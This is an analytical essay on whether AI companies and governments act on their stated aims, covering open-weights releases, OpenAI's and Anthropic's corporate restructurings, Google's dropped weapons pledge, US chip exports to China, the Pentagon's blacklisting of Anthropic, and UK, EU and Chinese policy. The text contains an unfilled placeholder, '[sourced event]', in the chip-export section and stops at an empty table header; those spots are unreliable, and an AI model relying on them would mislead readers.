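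On July 27, Amodei explained Anthropic's absence from the letter. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

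Critics suspected a commercial motive. According to PPC Land, Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Mandatory testing could favour Anthropic, because an open model would have to remain safe after users tried to remove its safeguards, but anyone who feared misuse would want the same test.

A commercial motive also can't explain why Anthropic refused to sign and OpenAI signed, since both sold closed models and were about to sell shares. Signing committed OpenAI to nothing, and Anthropic could have gained the same goodwill on the same terms. Instead it became the only frontier laboratory outside the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Next Web notes that Amodei had argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anthropic's refusal is therefore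 fairly good evidence that it believes what it says about open models, while OpenAI's signature is very weak evidence of a commitment to openness.

### Does openness follow competitive position?

The simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that developers open their best models when they are behind and close them when they lead.

| Developer and date | Position | Stated reason | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
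| Google, 2018–2019 | Leading | Help others build on its research | Opened BERT and T5, its best language models |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Leading | Competition and safety | Closed GPT-4 |
| Anthropic, since 2023 | Behind, later leading | Nobody can withdraw released weights | Never opened a model |
| Mistral, February 2024 | Second, by its own ranking | Revenue for research | Closed Mistral Large |
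| xAI, March 2024 | Behind | Openness, in contrast to OpenAI | Opened Grok-1 |
| Meta, July 2024 | Close behind | Avoid dependence on rivals; spread power | Opened Llama 3.1 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Close behind | Attract talent and build an ecosystem | Opened R1 |
| Meta, July 2025 | Further behind | New safety concerns | Became more selective |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Leading | Wide access to American AI | Opened gpt-oss, kept GPT-5 closed |
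| Alibaba, September 2025 | Behind | None prominent | Closed Qwen3-Max |
| Mistral, December 2025 | Well behind | Wide access | Opened Large 3 |
| Meta, April 2026 | Fourth | Open models to come later | Closed Muse Spark |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Close behind | Show original research | Opened Kimi K3 |
| Meta, October 2026 | Near the front, by its own account | Security and performance | Opened Muse Spark 1.2, kept Wonder closed |

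Seven of the 14 cases fit. Six do not: Google in 2018–2019, Anthropic in its early years, Mistral in February 2024, Alibaba, and Meta in both July 2025 and April 2026. Meta's position in October 2026 is too uncertain to count. The tally is only a rough guide because the cases are a selection and some of the rankings are debatable.

The evidence supports the hypothesis much better for leaders than for followers. Since 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, no developer in the table has released the weights of its best model while leading. Google did so earlier, when language models were research results and nobody had much of a business selling them. Followers have sometimes released the weights of their best models and sometimes withheld them.

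What a developer plans to sell explains some of the exceptions. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 but had no other product, so releasing Claude's weights would have left it with little to sell. Meta could afford to release Llama's weights in 2024 because it didn't sell access to models. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was planning paid versions of Meta's AI tools, so the reason he had given in 2024 no longer fully applied. Mistral and Moonshot are harder to explain this way, since both sell access to models whose weights they also release.

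The rival explanation is that developers withhold the weights of stronger models because those models are more dangerous. This fits the broad trend, and Zuckerberg, Amodei and OpenAI have all given it as a reason. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. If developers had withheld every model above some fixed level of danger, Meta would not have released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, since it is far more capable than the GPT-4 that OpenAI withheld in 2023.

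A more careful version of the safety argument avoids this problem by recognizing that the harm a release adds depends on which open models already exist. The leader's model would add the most, while a follower's might add little. Kimi K3 was already available when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Its availability reduced the added danger of Meta's release, but it also gave Meta a stronger competitive reason to release. Meta had also given the model additional safety training. The timing of the release is therefore consistent with both the safety explanation and the competitive one.

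The details of the releases better distinguish commercial motives from concern about danger. Licences that exclude large competitors protect revenue, while tests on a deliberately corrupted copy of a model, like OpenAI's, address danger. Both motives therefore seem to influence companies, to differing degrees. If Meta releases Muse Wonder's weights as soon as it has a stronger model to sell, without new safeguards and before anyone else has opened an equally capable model, its commercial position will explain the decision better than concern about danger.

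## Changes in mission and corporate structure

Two of OpenAI's founders agreed privately that the company should become less open more than two years before it told the public to expect this. The change could be an example of *mission drift*, in which an organisation's goals gradually change while its official purpose stays the same or is quietly reworded. But an organisation that seems to drift may have concealed its goals from the start, or its leaders may have honestly changed their minds after learning something.

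| Explanation | What private records would show | How the change would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission drift | Early leaders believed in the purpose; later ones seldom discuss it | Many small steps, each with a practical reason |
| Concealed goals | Early plans contradict what leaders were telling others | Often suddenly, once the pretence stops being useful |
| Honest revision | Leaders discuss new evidence before changing course | Openly, with reasons, and sometimes at a cost to the organisation |

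The direction of the changes is also evidence of whether leaders are revising honestly, because leaders who are learning should sometimes learn things that are bad for business. Suppose a developer revises its promises eight times, and seven of the revisions make it easier to grow. If each revision were independently as likely to help growth as to hinder it, the chance of at least seven helping would be about 3.5%. Such a pattern would be evidence against honest revision, unless one discovery, such as the true cost of training a model, explained most of the changes.

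### How means become ends

Sociologists can explain an organisation's drift from its stated goals without assuming that anyone lied. Robert Michels, who studied Germany's Social Democrats in *Political Parties* (1911), argued that a party needs paid officials to pursue its cause, but that these officials come to avoid anything that might endanger the party. In 1940 Robert Merton described how bureaucrats who learn rules as a means to an end come to follow them for their own sake. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) showed how outsiders can change an organisation's goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US development agency, won the support of powerful local farming interests by giving them a say in its work, and they steered it away from some of its conservation aims.

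An AI company that needs billions of dollars for chips is in a similar position to Selznick's agency, since investors and cloud providers can ask for something in return. Hiring can change its goals even if nobody changes their mind. If 80% of a company's first 200 employees joined because of safety, but only 20% of the next 4,800 did, the proportion who joined for that reason falls to 22%. Owning shares gives all employees a financial reason to dislike delays.

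Employees who object most strongly also tend to leave, which makes later objections less likely. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, started the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. They left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, according to former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

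### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that their research would be "free from financial obligations". In September 2017 several of them, including Musk, were planning a company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a call in which Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation that was still "essentially philanthropic" and to "not lose moral high ground". Sutskever preferred a new entity bound to the mission. The talks failed that month because the others refused to give Musk full control.

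The notes became public through Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its promise to remain a nonprofit. The most damaging are from Greg Brockman's private journal. In September 2017, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). On November 6 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

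OpenAI says that Musk had asked them to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and that they declined because accepting would have been deceptive. The longer extracts it published partly support this. The journal ranks a well-funded nonprofit as the second-best option and calls it "morally bankrupt" to convert without Musk. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Altman and Brockman had given assurances about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes her ruling that the notes could be read to suggest Brockman "intended to deceive". She therefore sent the case to trial.

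The trial did not settle the question because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury reached this verdict on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (Law360) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. The jury never reached that argument. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

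Brockman's journal is better evidence of motives than OpenAI's public writing, since he didn't expect outsiders to read it. It is evidence against the explanation that OpenAI gradually drifted into creating a for-profit company, because the founders chose that structure deliberately within two years. They may have concealed their preference from Musk for a while, but Musk had wanted a for-profit too. Their reasons were mixed. Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed it up, so the founders were predicting a later need for capital. They were right, and the company also made Brockman rich. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake was worth almost $30 billion.

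#### From the charter to the public benefit corporation

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI judges both the odds and the rival's values, so it can nearly always argue that the conditions aren't met. It kept competing with Anthropic in 2026, even while Anthropic was selling stronger models.

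In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps when OpenAI's valuation was about $500 billion, high enough that the caps might have started to limit some investors' profits. Altman had said that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. That change in circumstances was real and explains why the caps mattered less to the public, but OpenAI needed to remove them to raise money. SoftBank and other investors could have cut a planned $40 billion investment by billions if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

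The mission in OpenAI's tax filings also changed in stages. In the 2016 version, OpenAI promised to share its plans and capabilities openly, but it removed that promise from the 2018 filing. It added the word "safely" for 2022, then dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return for 2024. The newest wording closely follows the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which also lacked both. The deletion is therefore weaker evidence of a new goal than headlines suggested. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law* that losing "safely" was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

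Altman's April 2026 principles fit a company that intends to remain one of the leaders. In them, he defends OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power as a way to spread prosperity, whereas the charter had described circumstances in which OpenAI would stop competing and assist another project. Altman may have concluded that several developers will reach AGI at about the same time, which would leave no single project to assist. But this revision, like the removal of the profit caps, also made it easier for OpenAI to grow.

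### Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Within weeks, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as any then available, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

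When Claude 3 outscored GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024, some people in the AI safety community complained that Anthropic's leaders had privately assured them the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic had never published such a promise. The investor presentation suggests that its leaders already meant to compete at the frontier while publicly stressing restraint, which counts against the view that they simply drifted from their original aims. They may also have honestly changed their minds, because ChatGPT had started a commercial race a few months before the presentation and holding Claude back no longer did much to prevent one.

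#### The trust and the founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's directors accountable to the public. The trustees received special shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

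Before the 2026 share sale, Anthropic's founders sought extra votes for themselves. *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* (The Next Web) reports that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, so ordinary shares would have given him little control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of share described in the prospectus.

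| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three of seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
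| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders lose the Class F share after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. Until then, the trust's board majority is less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the decision to an employee vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the employees sided with the founders, the trust could count on only three of the seven directors. This helps explain why Mowshowitz thinks founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert,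 a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

Fried and Idan Reiter, who studied such arrangements, say that a large enough majority of investors can end the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation from before the share sale, and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this secrecy suggests weak terms, since publishing only the percentages required would do Anthropic little harm. However, companies keep many shareholder agreements private, so secrecy is not strong evidence of weakness. Without the percentages, outsiders cannot tell whether the founders' new votes would let them block an attempt to end the trust.

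#### Disagreement after the share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. More than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, protested outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nine days later, Nolan reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew beyond 5,000 employees, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

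These accounts are consistent with how hiring and departures would change a growing company. But former employees are more likely than current ones to be unhappy, and five sources are too few to show what 5,000 people think. Adler's judgement is also partly about Anthropic's success. Someone who thinks any leading company is likely to lose control of its AI would see a company as more dangerous once it became the leader, even if it had kept all its original values.

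### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. On February 4, 2025, it removed both pledges. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer listed uses it would refuse.

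Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in a post that day. They wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex world, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that supports national security. They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

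Concealment is an unlikely explanation, because Google gave up a contract in 2018. Honest revision is plausible, because the war in Ukraine had since changed many people's views about working with democratic armies. But Google removed its whole list of prohibited uses, although it could have allowed defensive systems and kept a ban on, for example, weapons that select human targets by themselves. Five months later, the US Defense Department awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so Google also had a commercial reason to want more freedom. Hassabis had a part in the change, although he and DeepMind's other founders had secured a promise against military use when they sold the company to Google in 2014.

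### Has legal structure changed a decision?

OpenAI's nonprofit status has changed at least one large decision. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose authority over charities gave them a say they would not have had over an ordinary company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), nonprofit law expert Ellen Aprill says the final settlement offers stronger protections than the earlier proposals.

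The same structure let OpenAI's board fire Altman in November 2023, but the decision lasted four days. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, although loyalty to Altman and the board's poor explanation could have led them to revolt anyway. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had caused the firing, so the episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. It does show that a board's legal right to remove a chief executive gives it little power if the staff can leave with that person.

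Fried and Reiter go further and argue that such guardians can damage their own cause. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused to renew an Israeli licensee's contract in 2021. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent. At OpenAI, Fried told Gioino, the directors who cared about safety are gone and Altman is still there. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and some of OpenAI's safety researchers might have left anyway.

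There is less evidence that a developer's legal form has decided a release or a contract. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, refused the military's terms in 2026, but Google, an ordinary company, had already dropped Project Maven. The trust did not prevent Anthropic from giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, but no public case shows the committee using it against management's wishes. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule at Anthropic requiring such release decisions to go to the board.

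A committee or trust may influence decisions even if it never publicly vetoes one, because managers who expect a refusal may not make the request. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to be similarly cautious because they know investors could remove them. To detect such influence, outsiders would need board minutes showing that a plan changed after a director or trustee objected.

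## What governments' money, institutions and trade decisions show

A government's decision on AI may involve several ministries, a legislature and a court, each wanting something different. This makes it harder for an outsider to work out what shaped the decision than to find out whether a trustee changed a company's plan, which requires only one board's minutes.

Elections also change who makes these decisions. The United States founded an AI safety institute under President Biden and renamed it under President Trump. Some spending is also secret. The US government publishes its total intelligence budget but not how much the agencies spend on AI, so public figures may understate spending on both military AI and the testing of dangerous models.

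### American money and a renamed institute

Trump's 2025 order made global dominance in AI the aim of US policy. Public spending is consistent with that.

| Purpose | Public commitment | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety testing | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute | Fiscal 2024 |
| Advanced AI for the military | Contracts with four developers, up to $200 million each | Two years from July 2025 |
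| Autonomous military systems | $13.4 billion requested | Fiscal 2026 |
| Computing infrastructure | Mostly federal land and faster permits for private projects | Since 2025 |

The four contracts could be worth $400 million a year, 40 times the institute's budget. That ratio is weak evidence of how officials rank safety, because testing, which requires experts and access to a model, costs less than buying equipment such as drones. The contract values are also maximums, so the Pentagon may spend less.

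The federal budget understates the US government's commitment to data centres. The $500 billion Stargate project, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, was privately funded. The government contributes by opening federal land and shortening environmental reviews, which leaves the environment less protected.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presenting the change as a break with rules that he said had held innovators back. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and went on testing models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It also took on the jobs of assessing foreign models and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. That September it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones, a finding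 that serves both safety and American leadership. The center's testing changed less than the new name suggests, but the added jobs show that its managers are now also responsible for American competitiveness.

### Chips for China

The United States wants its chipmakers to earn money abroad but also wants China to have less computing power. In April 2025 Trump banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden-era limits. He reversed the ban in July, Euronews (2026) reports. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

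The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, gave national security as the purpose of its January rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials review each application separately under the rule. Newsday reports that China may not use the chips for military purposes or import more than half as many as American customers buy, and that Nvidia's newest chips still could not be sold there. The US government takes 25% of the sales.

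By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Of these, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

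Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The small quantity is poor evidence of American restraint, because Beijing had been pressing its companies to buy Chinese chips. The approvals are better evidence of what Washington was willing to allow.

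Defenders of the sales deny that the two aims conflict. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when Trump approved them, has argued that selling China older chips keeps it dependent on American technology and gives it less reason to develop its own. If Trump believes this, the approvals reveal a disputed theory of security rather than indifference to it. But the government's 25% cut doesn't fit this theory well, because it makes American chips less profitable to sell or more expensive to buy, which helps Chinese competitors.

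Raising money for the Treasury is also an unconvincing motive. Assuming a price of $25,000 per chip, the government's 25% share of all approved sales would be about $5.5 billion, or roughly 0.1% of annual federal revenue. The chipmakers would keep three times as much, so their interests explain the policy better than the Treasury's.

#### Three approvals and a delay

The administration never agreed to sell China Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it was slow to act against companies suspected of helping China get them. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on six unnamed sources to report that Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5, but the Commerce Department did not carry it out. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms over the internet and that US officials are investigating for possible smuggling.

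At the November meeting, the Treasury, defence and trade chiefs and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted restrictions. Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump sided with the majority, but according to the sources, Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick at an earlier meeting that day, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

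On November 16 Commerce finally issued a rule that restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule was meant to stop China from using advanced American chips remotely (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Nvidia said that week it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite its approvals. On November 20 Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits.

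If the sources are right, the United States went six months without a policy to carry out a decision the president had already made. Most of the officials in the room were concerned about the smuggling, so the inaction alone does not show that the government did not mind it. But Trump could have dismissed Lutnick, his commerce secretary, and his tolerance of the delay is some evidence that he gave the matter low priority, or that Lutnick had changed his mind in private, as one official said had happened before.

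The rule came shortly after [sourced event], which made further delay more embarrassing. The decision is better evidence that security wins when neglecting it becomes embarrassing than that it always came first.

### Trump's autumn statements

Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, the Associated Press reported. On September 29, he presented the voluntary safety accord that six companies had signed. On October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

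In early November, around the time he approved the action on diverted chips, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. That was milder than his "hoax" remark. On November 19, three days after the chip rule, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

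Trump's tone changed more than his policy did. The accord binds no company. The chip rule is binding, but it limits who may use American hardware, not what American developers may build. Both are consistent with what he said on November 19 and with the 2025 order on dominance, so his words and conduct on regulation largely agree. He also had a reason to sound firmest in front of foreign governments, because they can write rules that burden American companies.

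The Super Intelligence Force is harder to interpret. Trump would have little reason to create a body to manage a danger he thought entirely imaginary, but an intelligence chief may spend more time on Chinese AI than on American accidents. The force's budget, and whether it can delay a dangerous American model, would show which problem Trump created it to solve.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, one of the four contracts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,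 2026).

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

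On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

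Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations, in different courts.

#### Two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that ruling in detail.

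| | Lin, San Francisco | Katsas, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
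| Outcome | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about motive, finding no causal link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety.

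Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and being called a security threat.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s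 Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

#### Anthropic's priorities

Hegseth spelled out the penalty two days before Anthropic refused, so most of it cannot have surprised the company. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence than if Anthropic had expected to lose only a $200 million contract. According to Nolan, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. A company that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to take that risk.

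The refusal reveals a narrow priority. Anthropic accepted offensive cyber operations, and after the break it briefed officials on its Mythos model and offered national security customers free help with cyber defence. Its objection to autonomous weapons also rested on what current models can do. If Anthropic still refused once Claude was reliable enough, that would be evidence of a deeper objection. Its objection to mass surveillance rested partly on rights, so better models would not remove it.

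#### The Pentagon's priorities

Hegseth's department said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Its conduct does not fit that fear well. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

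Katsas answered the last point by arguing that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. This does make the Pentagon dependent on Anthropic, but it would depend on any developer in the same way. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

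A better explanation is that the Pentagon did not want any supplier to have a say in how it used AI. Hegseth's January order supports this, because it covered every developer and came before the public break. But the Pentagon could have achieved that aim by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It did not also need to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. A wish to punish Anthropic or frighten other suppliers better explains that restriction.

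The Pentagon valued control over its suppliers more than access to a model it admired. The choice was easier because it had alternatives, including OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of the break. Had Claude been the only capable model, the same desire for control might have led Hegseth to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it.

### The United Kingdom

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The government also turned a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding into the world's first AI safety institute. By January 2025 a new Labour government was presenting AI mainly as a source of growth, and that year's spending review gave £2 billion to its AI action plan.

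In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and studying how people might lose control of AI. It reports funding of about £66 million a year, more than eight times what Congress set aside for the American institute in fiscal 2024, although the UK economy is about an eighth the size of the American one.

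The institute's budget is better evidence than its name of whether the government still cares about catastrophic risk. A government that had lost interest could have let the institute shrink without much protest, especially while public money was tight. But the government did put growth ahead of regulation. Labour promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The Treasury pays for testing, which costs developers very little. A binding law might have discouraged companies from making investments that ministers wanted, so Britain kept the safety measure that conflicted least with growth.

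### The European Union

In July 2025 a European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act's timetable, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Its plan delayed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on those later dates in May 2026.

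The Commission explained that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and that many countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to cut costs for European businesses, after former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi argued in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was partly to blame for Europe's weak growth.

The details help separate these reasons. The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with the later dates only as a limit. That suggests concern about unworkable rules, since a government that only wanted to spare companies would have less reason to let the duties start early. But the same package also loosened the duty on companies to teach their staff about AI and extended concessions for small firms to larger ones. Late standards don't explain those changes, which fit the growth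 aim.

The delay also left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The EU therefore kept the rules that most concern frontier developers while postponing those that affect many more European companies. This is consistent with Article 1 of the Act, which lists both uptake and protection as aims, but when the timetable became difficult, the EU delayed some of the protections.

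### China

China's leaders want a large AI industry and firm control over political speech. Chatbots can bring these aims into conflict because nobody can check all their answers in advance. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator published draft rules that would have required content generated by AI services to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.

The final rules, which took effect that August, called for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. They also exempted research and internal company use. Services for the public still had to uphold "core socialist values", and those able to influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

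A 2024 technical standard reflects the same compromise. Developers must test that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. They must also test that it refuses no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The second limit matters for growth because, without it, a developer could satisfy the censors with a chatbot that avoids anything sensitive and is of little use.

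Chinese regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the controls did not prevent a large market. But every service offered to the public had to pay for filters and wait for approval, requirements that a government interested only in growth would not have imposed. In this case China relaxed its rules on scope and accuracy but not on political content.

### Which aim prevailed

| Government | Stated aim | Conflicting aim | Decision | Which aim prevailed |
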